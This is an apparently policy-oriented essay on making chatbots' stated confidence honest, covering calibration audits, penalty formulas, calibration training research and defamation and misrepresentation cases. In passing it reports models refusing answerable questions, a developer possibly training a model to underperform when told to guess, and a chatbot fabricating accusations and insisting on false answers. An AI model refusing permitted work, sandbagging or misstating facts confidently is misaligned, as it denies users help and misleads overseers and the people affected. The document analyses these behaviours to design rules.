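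The number of answers in the top confidence band matters most, but the auditor can't know it in advance because it depends on the confidence the model states. The auditor should therefore keep drawing questions until the band contains an agreed number of answers. Smaller breaches take more answers to detect. Suppose the contract requires at least 92% accuracy for answers stated at 95% confidence. If the model's true accuracy were 86%, the breach would be obvious from 500 answers. The auditor would need about 1,200 to catch a model with a true accuracy of 90% four times out of five, while wrongly failing a model at exactly 92% only one time in 20.

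These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If a model has learned the wrong deadline for one state, 50 questions about that deadline will produce 50 errors, but they are evidence of only one gap in its knowledge. Asking the same question several times doesn't help much. ConfidenceBench ran each model three times and collected 600 answers from it, but those answers covered only 200 questions.

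### Who grades the answers

The grader has to be considerably more accurate than the model. If a model is right 95% of the time and the grader misjudges 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the model will appear to be right only 93.2% of the time. Ren and colleagues' automated labels for lying matched human labels in 86.4% of cases, and a grader with that rate of agreement would be too inaccurate to test a 95% band.

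The answer key may also be wrong. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of OpenAI's test, partly because some of the original reference answers were incorrect. A company should therefore be able to challenge a grade by producing an authoritative source. An independent tester could reasonably use a model for the first round of grading, then have people check every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right. These reviewers shouldn't know which company's model they are grading or the confidence stated with each answer.

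### Answers that contain many claims

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims. An answer about a tenant's deposit might give the deadline, the deductions a landlord can make, the notice the tenant should send and the court that hears disputes. OpenAI's main measure for Astra is whether a response contains any error, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about a one in three chance of containing at least one error.

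Counting individual claims avoids this but rewards padding. FActScore (Min et al., 2023), a well-known method of this kind, splits a biography into short statements and checks each against Wikipedia. An answer with the wrong deposit deadline and 19 obvious truths about renting would count as 95% accurate by this method.

A better rule is to grade only the material claims. Before the test, the auditor would list the facts that matter for each question, such as the deadline and the permitted deductions. The auditor would then place each claim the answer makes about those facts in a confidence band according to its hedge, or in the top band if it has none. "The limit is 30 days, though the rules on cleaning costs may vary" would count as a confident error about the deadline and a hedged claim about cleaning.

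Some hedges cover a whole answer, as in "I'm not certain about any of this, so check with a housing adviser." The auditor can apply such a hedge to every claim in the answer, as long as the contract gives it a confidence level. If the chatbot adds it to every answer, all its claims will fall into one low band. The calibration test will then show that the model is underconfident, and its Brier score will show that the hedge doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

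## Setting penalties for confident and hedged errors

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question should guess if wrong answers lose no marks, and leave it blank if they lose enough. Developers tune their models to the scores and penalties they face, so a penalty for false answers affects how often a model guesses, hedges or declines, as well as how often it is wrong.

### When it pays to answer

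In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the price of a mistake in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

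This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The 2025 paper lists it as 2, but the formula gives 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should decline. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty rises to 9 points, and a model with an 80% chance should also decline because it would lose 1 point on average.

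Most tests in effect set the threshold at zero. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

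A simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. In one test, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer that competes on accuracy would reject this change, while one that pays penalties for errors would probably adopt it.

When the researchers told four leading models the penalty for a mistake, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have since replaced them, but a regulator could use the same test to check whether a current model answers more cautiously as the penalty rises.

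### Why liability for errors alone leads to hedging

Ordinary liability is like an exam that deducts points for wrong answers but gives none for right ones, so the best strategy is to leave every answer blank. Users partly offset this incentive to stay silent, because they pay for chatbots that help them and leave those that don't. But their reward for a confident answer may be small compared with the penalty for a wrong one.

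Suppose a company earns $1 from a right answer if its chatbot gives it confidently and 90 cents if the chatbot hedges. A confident error costs the company $10 in damages, and the law excuses hedged errors. Compared with hedging, a confident answer earns the company ten cents more when it is right and loses the company $10 when it is wrong, so confidence is more profitable only if the answer is more than 99% likely to be right. The company would have its chatbot hedge everything else, much as public companies fill their filings with boilerplate warnings. Users could no longer tell an answer that is 98% likely to be right from one that is 50% likely.

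Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme version of this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions and state its confidence. In runs where they rewarded only the match between confidence and accuracy, accuracy fell almost to zero on all the question sets, because a model can achieve perfect calibration by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

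A reward for right answers solved the problem only if it was large enough. When the researchers doubled the weight on calibration, the model gave up on many of the harder questions. On one question set, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. A heavy fine could similarly lead a commercial chatbot to stop answering the questions that users find hardest to answer elsewhere.

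### A fine that makes honest confidence pay

A fine for errors can discourage both overconfidence and needless hedging if it rises with stated confidence at the right rate. The formula below is an illustration, and no law uses it.

Let c be the confidence that the chatbot states, from 0 to 1. Assume that users reward a right answer in proportion to c, so the company earns c from it, and that a wrong answer earns nothing and brings a fine F(c). If the true chance of being right is p, the company expects:

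p × c − (1 − p) × F(c)

Stating slightly more confidence earns more if the answer is right and raises the fine if it is wrong. Honest reporting is best if these effects cancel out exactly when c equals p, which requires the fine to rise at the rate c/(1 − c). This is Kalai's penalty with stated confidence in place of the threshold. Adding up that rate from zero to c gives the fine:

F(c) = −c − ln(1 − c)

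The last column of the table shows what the company expects from an answer that is in fact 70% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Fine if wrong | Expected result when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 3.62 | −0.39 |

The company does best by stating 70%. Understating its confidence by 20 points raises its penalty by about 0.05, while overstating it by 20 points raises the penalty by about 0.13, so a company that is unsure of its model's accuracy should lean towards stating lower confidence. Tan and colleagues used the same formula as a training reward and also found that it favours underconfidence over overconfidence.

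The chatbot in the calibration example gave 500 answers at 95% confidence, and 430 were right. If one unit is worth $1, the company earned about $409 from those answers and paid $143 in fines for the 70 errors. If the chatbot had stated its actual accuracy of 86%, the company would have earned $39 less, or $370, and paid $66 less in fines, or $77.

The formula assumes that the company cares about its average result, that the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and that the regulator catches every error. If the regulator catches only one error in ten, the fine is effectively a tenth as large, and a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by claiming 91%. The regulator could multiply the fine by ten to compensate, but grading a random sample of answers and scaling up the total would be better, because users are unlikely to report all kinds of error equally often.

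The weakest assumption is that users reward only right answers. People usually decide whether they like an answer before they find out whether it is true, and many never find out. If a confident wrong answer earns the company as much as a confident right one, the company does best under this fine when its model states a confidence of 1/(2 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right. The stated confidence would be 67% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and still 50% for one that was almost certainly wrong.

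A larger fine can correct this. The company would pay back what it earned from the wrong answer plus the original fine, for a total of −ln(1 − c), or 0.69 at 50% confidence, 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%. Courts already order companies to give up profits from wrongdoing in other contexts. Measuring what a company earned from one answer would be difficult, however, so a regulator would have to use an estimate, such as the average revenue per answer.

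Both fines grow without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%, so the rule needs a cap, such as treating every claim above 99% as 99%. The fine for the same error can also vary between attempts. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model can give the same answer with different confidence scores. If one user sees a wrong date at 60% confidence and another sees it at 95%, the company's original fine would be 0.32 for the first and 2.05 for the second. An auditor could ask each question several times and charge the average.

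### Training models on such scores

Developers could respond to such a fine by training their models on a similar score. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and is trained to favor those that earn the highest reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 0.99 and a wrong one lost 0.81. They proved that a model maximises this reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. They trained the model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some relevant paragraphs so that it sometimes lacked the evidence it needed.

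The trained model got 62.1% of such questions right, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only on accuracy. The trained model's calibration error was 0.03, and the accuracy-trained model's was 0.37. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the trained model was slightly more accurate, and its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. The training therefore carried over to new subjects, but the average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is still too large for users to rely on that confidence.

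Transfer was weaker in other experiments. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a similar reward reduced a model's calibration error from 42 to 16 percentage points on trivia questions like those it had trained on. The error stayed at about 33 points on maths problems. A company therefore can't assume that training on general knowledge will make its chatbot's confidence reliable on drug doses.

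In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues rescaled Kalai's penalty and averaged it over every possible threshold to create a reward. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on maths. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model had a calibration error of 0.03 and got 76% right, compared with 0.22 and 71% for a model trained only on accuracy.

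Training on the illustrative fine has had mixed results. Tan and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by less than three percentage points on three of their four question sets. On the fourth, a collection of difficult maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group fell from 53% to 33%, compared with 51% after training on Damani's gentler score. A developer facing the fine could still train on the gentler score, because a model does best under both by reporting its confidence honestly.

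Developers can also train a model to follow a threshold given with the question. Wu and his colleagues tried this first and failed. Their model refused to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and the threshold barely affected its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure mainly to a training step that rescaled the rewards and so hid the difference between large and small penalties. Its method removes that step and limits the largest penalties, which would otherwise make training unstable.

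Their model declined about 19% of questions when instructed to aim for 10% accuracy and 49% when instructed to aim for 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was below the 90% target, but it suggests that one model can apply a stricter standard to medicine than to film trivia.

These experiments used small models and mostly short questions with definite answers. They are good evidence that developers can train models to express confidence honestly with little loss of accuracy, at least on familiar subjects. They don't show that a chatbot will express the right amount of doubt in a long conversation.

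### Too little doubt and too much

Models still hedge too rarely when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. If the law had reduced the penalty for hedged errors, these models would still have incurred the full penalty for three-quarters of their errors, so their developers would have had plenty to gain from better hedging.

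Models also answer questions they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on questions with missing evidence, false assumptions or no agreed answer. On one medical set, models almost never declined when they should have. Bigger models were hardly better at this on average, so a drafter can't expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

But models sometimes decline questions they can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano a logic test in which every question had a definite answer. The model got 61.9% right when it had to choose an answer. When "unknown" was added as an option, it chose that for 69.4% of the questions. Since it had got only 38.1% wrong before, it must have declined at least 31% of the questions after previously answering them correctly. Some of those correct answers were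 probably lucky guesses, but it is unlikely that all were.

A rule that punished only errors would make these needless refusals more common.

### A minimum of useful answers

A simple limit on refusals would penalize a model for admitting real ignorance. Wu and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which measures how often the model would have been right if it had answered. If the threshold is 75%, the model passes if fewer than 75% of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

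Suppose a chatbot declines to answer 200 of 1,000 questions about tenants' rights. An auditor asks those 200 again and requests its best guess. If it gets 170 right (85%), it was too cautious, but if it gets 60 right (30%), its refusals were reasonable.

GPT-5-mini would pass this test easily. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess on SimpleQA instead of abstaining, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, adding about six right answers and 56 wrong ones.

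A model with no knowledge would also pass, because nearly all its guesses would be wrong. A contract should therefore add an absolute minimum, for example that the chatbot must answer at least 700 of 1,000 voting questions correctly while expressing no more doubt than "likely". The chatbot could then miss the target by declining, hedging too heavily or being wrong, and the company could choose how to improve it.

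The auditor should leave out questions that nobody could answer reliably. *RefusalBench* (2025) lists reasons to decline, including ambiguous wording, contradictory sources, missing information and false premises. If a user asks for "the deadline" without naming a state, the chatbot should ask which state they live in, and the auditor should count that question as a useful response.

A company could cheat by training its model to do badly when told to guess. Comparing the model with its competitors would expose this. If most similar models correctly answer a question that this one declines, the auditor can count the refusal as needless, regardless of how the model does when told to guess.

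### How much less a hedged error should cost

Not penalizing hedged errors is the simplest policy and is easy to explain, but it gives the company a reason to mislead users with dishonest hedges. If errors stated at less than 80% confidence go unpenalized and users reward confidence, the company does best when its model claims 79% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being right.

A reduced penalty is better, and it doesn't have to follow the formula exactly. A regulator could allow three levels of confidence, 50%, 75% and 95%, with fines of 0.19, 0.64 and 2.05. Claiming 95% would then be worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above about 88%, and claiming 75% rather than 50% only when it was above about 64%. As in the calibration test, the top level would include unhedged statements and hedges that don't meet the conditions for protection.

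Multiplying the fine for more dangerous errors distorts the model's stated confidence, and the distortion is greatest on the most dangerous subjects. If the fine is ten times as high and users' rewards stay the same, a model with a 90% chance of being right does best by claiming only 47%.

The harm a wrong answer could do should help decide whether the chatbot answers at all. If a right answer is worth B to the user and a wrong one costs L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(B + L). For a shop's closing time, a right answer might save the user $2 of effort and a wrong one might waste $10, so the threshold is 83%. For a registration deadline, a right answer might save $1 of effort, while a wrong one could keep someone from voting. If the law valued that loss at $99, the threshold would be 99%.

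Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they thought such a penalty was impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and the user. Their objection is convincing for a benchmark with thousands of unrelated questions. A legislature has an easier task because it can set thresholds for a few broad subjects and accept that they will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are.

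### Medicine, law and elections

Elections are the easiest case for a strict threshold. The right answers are on record, the user can't recover a missed vote, and a chatbot that declines to answer can link to the election office, so the user loses perhaps a minute. The same is true of many legal deadlines, such as California's 21 days for returning a deposit, where the chatbot can link to the statute.

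Medicine is harder because failing to answer can also be dangerous. Suppose a right answer to an urgent question about symptoms is worth $500 to the user on average, and a wrong one costs $1,500. The chatbot should then answer if it is more than 75% confident. The threshold is this low because the user also loses a lot if the chatbot says nothing. A rule that required 99% confidence for every medical answer would make the chatbot withhold much of the advice that people need most.

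A drafter should therefore set different confidence thresholds for different medical questions. The chatbot can look up the maximum dose of a common drug on the official label, so it should state the figure only when almost certain and otherwise refer the user to a pharmacist. For urgent symptoms, it should always say when to seek emergency help, even if it is unsure of the cause. The auditor should count a refusal to do so as an error.

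### Can a hedged falsehood do as much harm?

One view is that the law has no reason to penalize a hedged error less than a confident one when both cause the same harm. A patient who takes twice the safe dose is just as ill whether the chatbot said "the limit is eight tablets" or "I think the limit is eight tablets, but check the label". On this view, a lower penalty for the second answer lets companies reduce their liability by adding a few words.

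The objection holds for the patient who takes the tablets, but it leaves out patients who check the dose first. Suppose 100 people read the wrong dose, and 80 would follow it if it were stated confidently but only 50 if it were hedged. The hedge would then prevent 30 overdoses. The experiments on first-person hedges support the direction of this effect, though not these numbers. A law that set the same penalty for both answers would give the company no reason to add the hedge.

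A lower fine also doesn't have to reduce compensation for the 50 people who took the tablets. The fine should depend on stated confidence because its purpose is to influence how the company trains its model. Compensation is meant to repair a loss, so it should depend on the loss and on whether the hedge gave that person a realistic chance to avoid it. Someone who ignored a clear instruction to check the label in their hand might receive less, but someone who had no label and no open pharmacy probably shouldn't.

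The objection holds where hedges don't change what people do. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. A company can often find out whether its users disregard them, for example by measuring how many open the link to the official source. If users follow hedged answers about doses as often as confident ones, the discount should not apply to doses, and the chatbot should decline to answer questions about them unless it meets the threshold.

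## Deciding whose knowledge counts and who pays

Unlike liability under most laws against falsehood, a fine that rises with a chatbot's stated confidence does not depend on what anyone at the company knew. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, must prove scienter. Because a company has no mind, courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### How courts find a company's state of mind

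The case is easy when a chief executive announces a sales figure she knows is false. It is harder when she doesn't know the figure is false but someone else at the company does.

Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Investors alleged that its chief executive had said demand for its main product was strong when demand was falling. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the Supreme Court held that investors must allege facts that make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation. The Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit, where Judge Posner had to consider whose scienter mattered.

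Posner imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates the company's earnings, and senior managers who repeat the figure in good faith. The managers may have been careless, but nobody meant to deceive, so the company hasn't committed fraud. But investors don't always have to name a guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody who knew better must have approved the announcement. Tellabs's statements concerned its most important products. Posner found it hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements knew the truth, and the court let the case proceed.

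Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank hadn't reported the withdrawals as the law required. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Courts mostly reject this method for securities fraud, because separate facts known to different employees don't add up to an intention to deceive.

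Posner's inference about General Motors works because people approve public announcements, and the larger the error, the less likely they all missed it. Nobody approves a chatbot's sentence before the user reads it. A huge error is also much weaker evidence of what a chatbot's owner knew, since a model can invent a criminal conviction as easily as it can get a date wrong. A drafter who wants knowledge to matter must therefore look for evidence of it somewhere other than in the approval of individual sentences.

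### What the developer learned from its tests

A developer usually knows that its model makes mistakes and roughly how often. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) tested whether that knowledge is enough to make the developer liable for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters still sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons at length.

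Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. Judge Tracie Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and hadn't rebutted an expert who called OpenAI's efforts "industry-leading". As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which in defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Walters had also admitted he suffered no actual damages.

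The judge was right that a general awareness of error shouldn't establish fault, or every developer would be at fault for every mistake. But "probably false" is a poor test for a truthfulness obligation. If a company's tests show that its chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, each answer is still probably right. The company could give a million such answers, expect about 330,000 of them to be false, and never know that any particular answer was probably false. A drafter should ask what the company knew about the chatbot's error rate on the subject. If the tested rate was well above an agreed level, and the company released the chatbot without a fix or an adequate warning, the rule should treat the release as reckless.

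OpenAI's disclaimers supported the finding that it had taken care, and they helped persuade the judge that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. But besides the standing notice, Riehl had received warnings about the specific answer he was reading. AEI, a think tank, notes that ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link he provided and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Riehl also already knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Section 11 likewise denies compensation to a buyer who knew the truth. *Walters* is therefore weak authority for the view that a general disclaimer protects a company against a user who believed the answer.

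Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the ruling's assumption about reasonable users will be harder to sustain as people come to rely on AI in daily life and at work.

### What complaints told the company

A complaint gives the company more specific knowledge than a test does, because it identifies a particular falsehood. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google received several complaints from him. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, and two months later wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department then received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Over the next two months, he says, Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements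 about him, including that he had been accused of sexual assault and had a criminal record.

In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robert Starbuck's defamation claim against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. The court won't attribute malice to Google as a whole, which resembles the usual approach to corporate scienter. Google objected that the letters had reached its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge replied that building and managing such tools is a team effort, and that she couldn't yet rule out the legal department as one of the groups responsible.

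Her ruling settles little about liability. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive. The judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win. She didn't know what the letters said, and she left Google's disclaimers for later because she had no evidence of what users had seen.

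One of her reasons was that fabricated sources can support a finding of actual malice, and Starbuck alleges that Google's tools fabricated theirs. This reasoning applies poorly to language models. A reporter who invents a source almost certainly knows it, but a model can invent one without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. The invention alone is therefore weak evidence of what the company's staff knew.

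German courts have put less weight on state of mind. In January 2026 two related Munich publishers found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, connected them with subscription scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to one company's name. The overview confused the publishers with unrelated businesses. They complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 produced much the same text.

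In LG München I (2026), the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the AI overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the question in their own words and made a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check those links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't normally excuse it, and that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

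Under German law, an order to stop requires no fault, but damages for an unlawful injury generally require intent or negligence. The same division makes sense for a truthfulness obligation. Anyone who can correct a falsehood should have to do so, even if they were blameless when the model first produced it.

The judges considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide because Google had received one. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare its overview with the linked pages without contacting their owners. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview is.

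Other German courts have differed on whether to treat AI output as the operator's own. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that Campact, a campaigning organisation funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting it appear on Grok's account. But on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. According to Grünecker, the court thought users understood them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly conflict. Google told reporters it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Richard Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

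The Munich approach to complaints is more useful to a drafter. A complaint that identifies the false statement and supplies some evidence should give the company a deadline, perhaps five working days. If the falsehood continues after that, the law can treat the company as knowing about it. The company should have to check the statement rather than delete it on request, because otherwise people would use complaints to suppress accurate reports about themselves. And because a model can repeat a falsehood in new words, the company should test its correction on, say, 20 versions of the question.

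### What the deployer knew

A deployer often knows the right answer even when the developer can't know it. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

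Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's link to the airline's policy page didn't excuse the error, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada had written the policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

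A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court rejected the claim in a decision that became public in January 2026. It held that an AI system can't itself make a binding promise, and that this promise didn't express the provider's intention either. The court said the provider could be liable for the wrong information only if it was at fault. It found no fault, because the provider had warned users about errors and used recognised methods to improve accuracy. The user also hadn't shown that the answer caused him any real loss.

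The two decisions are fairly consistent. A customer can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to state the airline's fares correctly, but few people would expect a chatbot to be authorised to promise 100,000 yuan if it is wrong. If the Hangzhou provider had sold campus tours and its chatbot had misquoted their price, Moffatt's case would have been the closer comparison.

A deployer's instructions can be even better evidence of what it knew, because a person wrote them. One example is the insurer's instruction to its chatbot to recommend Plan A.

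### What the model's own reasoning shows

Suppose a model opens the county's website, writes the correct deadline in its reasoning and then gives the voter a different date. The log proves that the system had the right information, which is good evidence that a better design would have avoided the error. It doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the error. Tests of a model's beliefs have the same limit, since they measure the system and not what the company knew.

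A model's statements about itself need even more caution. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a tool he accused of constantly making false statements. The judge let both admissions stand for now, because it was at least possible that the tool could track its users and understand its own design. Neither seems likely. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and models readily make up precise figures. Google's records would be much better evidence, so a court should treat such an admission as a reason to ask for them.

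A truthfulness obligation should treat a company as knowing whatever a reasonable check of its own tests, complaints and automated alerts would have revealed, even if no single employee saw them all. This rule is closer to *Bank of New England* than to *Tellabs*. Posner's objection to adding up employees' knowledge has less force here, because the rule would establish carelessness or recklessness about a subject, not an intention to deceive. The rule also prevents a company from protecting itself by keeping its testers and product managers apart.

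### A risky agent without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying objective standards instead of looking for intent in an AI system. If liability depends on intention, and AI systems have none in the human sense, a company could escape liability by having software do what an employee used to do. The law already uses objective standards widely. A court can ask whether conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, without determining what anyone was thinking.

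Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design, deploy and use a program, so the program itself wouldn't be the defendant. They argue that the actual-malice rule in defamation law exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs, and a program can't be afraid. They compare a defamatory chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist.

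One objection is that a developer facing liability for every careless error about a politician might have its model refuse to discuss politicians at all. This is another reason to pair liability with a minimum rate of useful answers. Whether the constitution protects a model's output is a separate question.

An objective standard also has to specify what a reasonable developer would do. Walters lost on negligence partly because he didn't show this. Goldman's blog adds that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will therefore tend to meet it. Comparing error rates across several products, as Evans and his colleagues proposed, would give a court a firmer standard than the largest company's practices.

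A model that makes random errors also differs from one that a company has designed to deceive. If Starbuck's allegation of engineered bias were true, most people would want a heavier penalty than for an accidental falsehood. Ayres and Balkin's approach allows for this, because Google's staff would have intended the deception. A statute could use an objective standard for ordinary liability and reserve its highest penalties for cases where a person chose the falsehood.

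Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat a system's own conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies that nobody had given them, and propose a set of factors for deciding when a given legal doctrine should count such conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. These factors could help courts apply existing laws that require intent, such as fraud, which would have to be rewritten under a purely objective approach. Drafters can choose the standard of fault for a new truthfulness obligation, so they have little need for a test that courts would take years to settle.

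### Defamation, negligent misrepresentation and product liability

A legislature might decide that existing legal claims make a new obligation unnecessary. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined several of these claims in US law and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and argued that courts should consider how each system works.

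Design matters partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided. A search tool that only quotes websites has a much better claim to this protection than one that composes its own answer. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case.

**Defamation** law protects the person a statement is about, so it doesn't help a voter who receives the wrong deadline. It works best where a falsehood costs an identifiable business money. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that, according to the complaint, former customers said they had cancelled contracts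 after finding similar claims through Google. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a letter in which the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River alleges that readers believed the statement and acted on it. If the court decides that Wolf River isn't a public figure, the company will probably have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

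**Negligent misrepresentation** protects the person who relied on the statement, so it comes closest to what a truthfulness obligation needs. American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law. Under it, businesses are liable for carelessly supplying false information to guide others in their business transactions, but usually only to a limited group of people they meant to inform. Air Canada's customers were such a group, but the public users of a free general-purpose chatbot probably aren't, and many of their questions have nothing to do with business.

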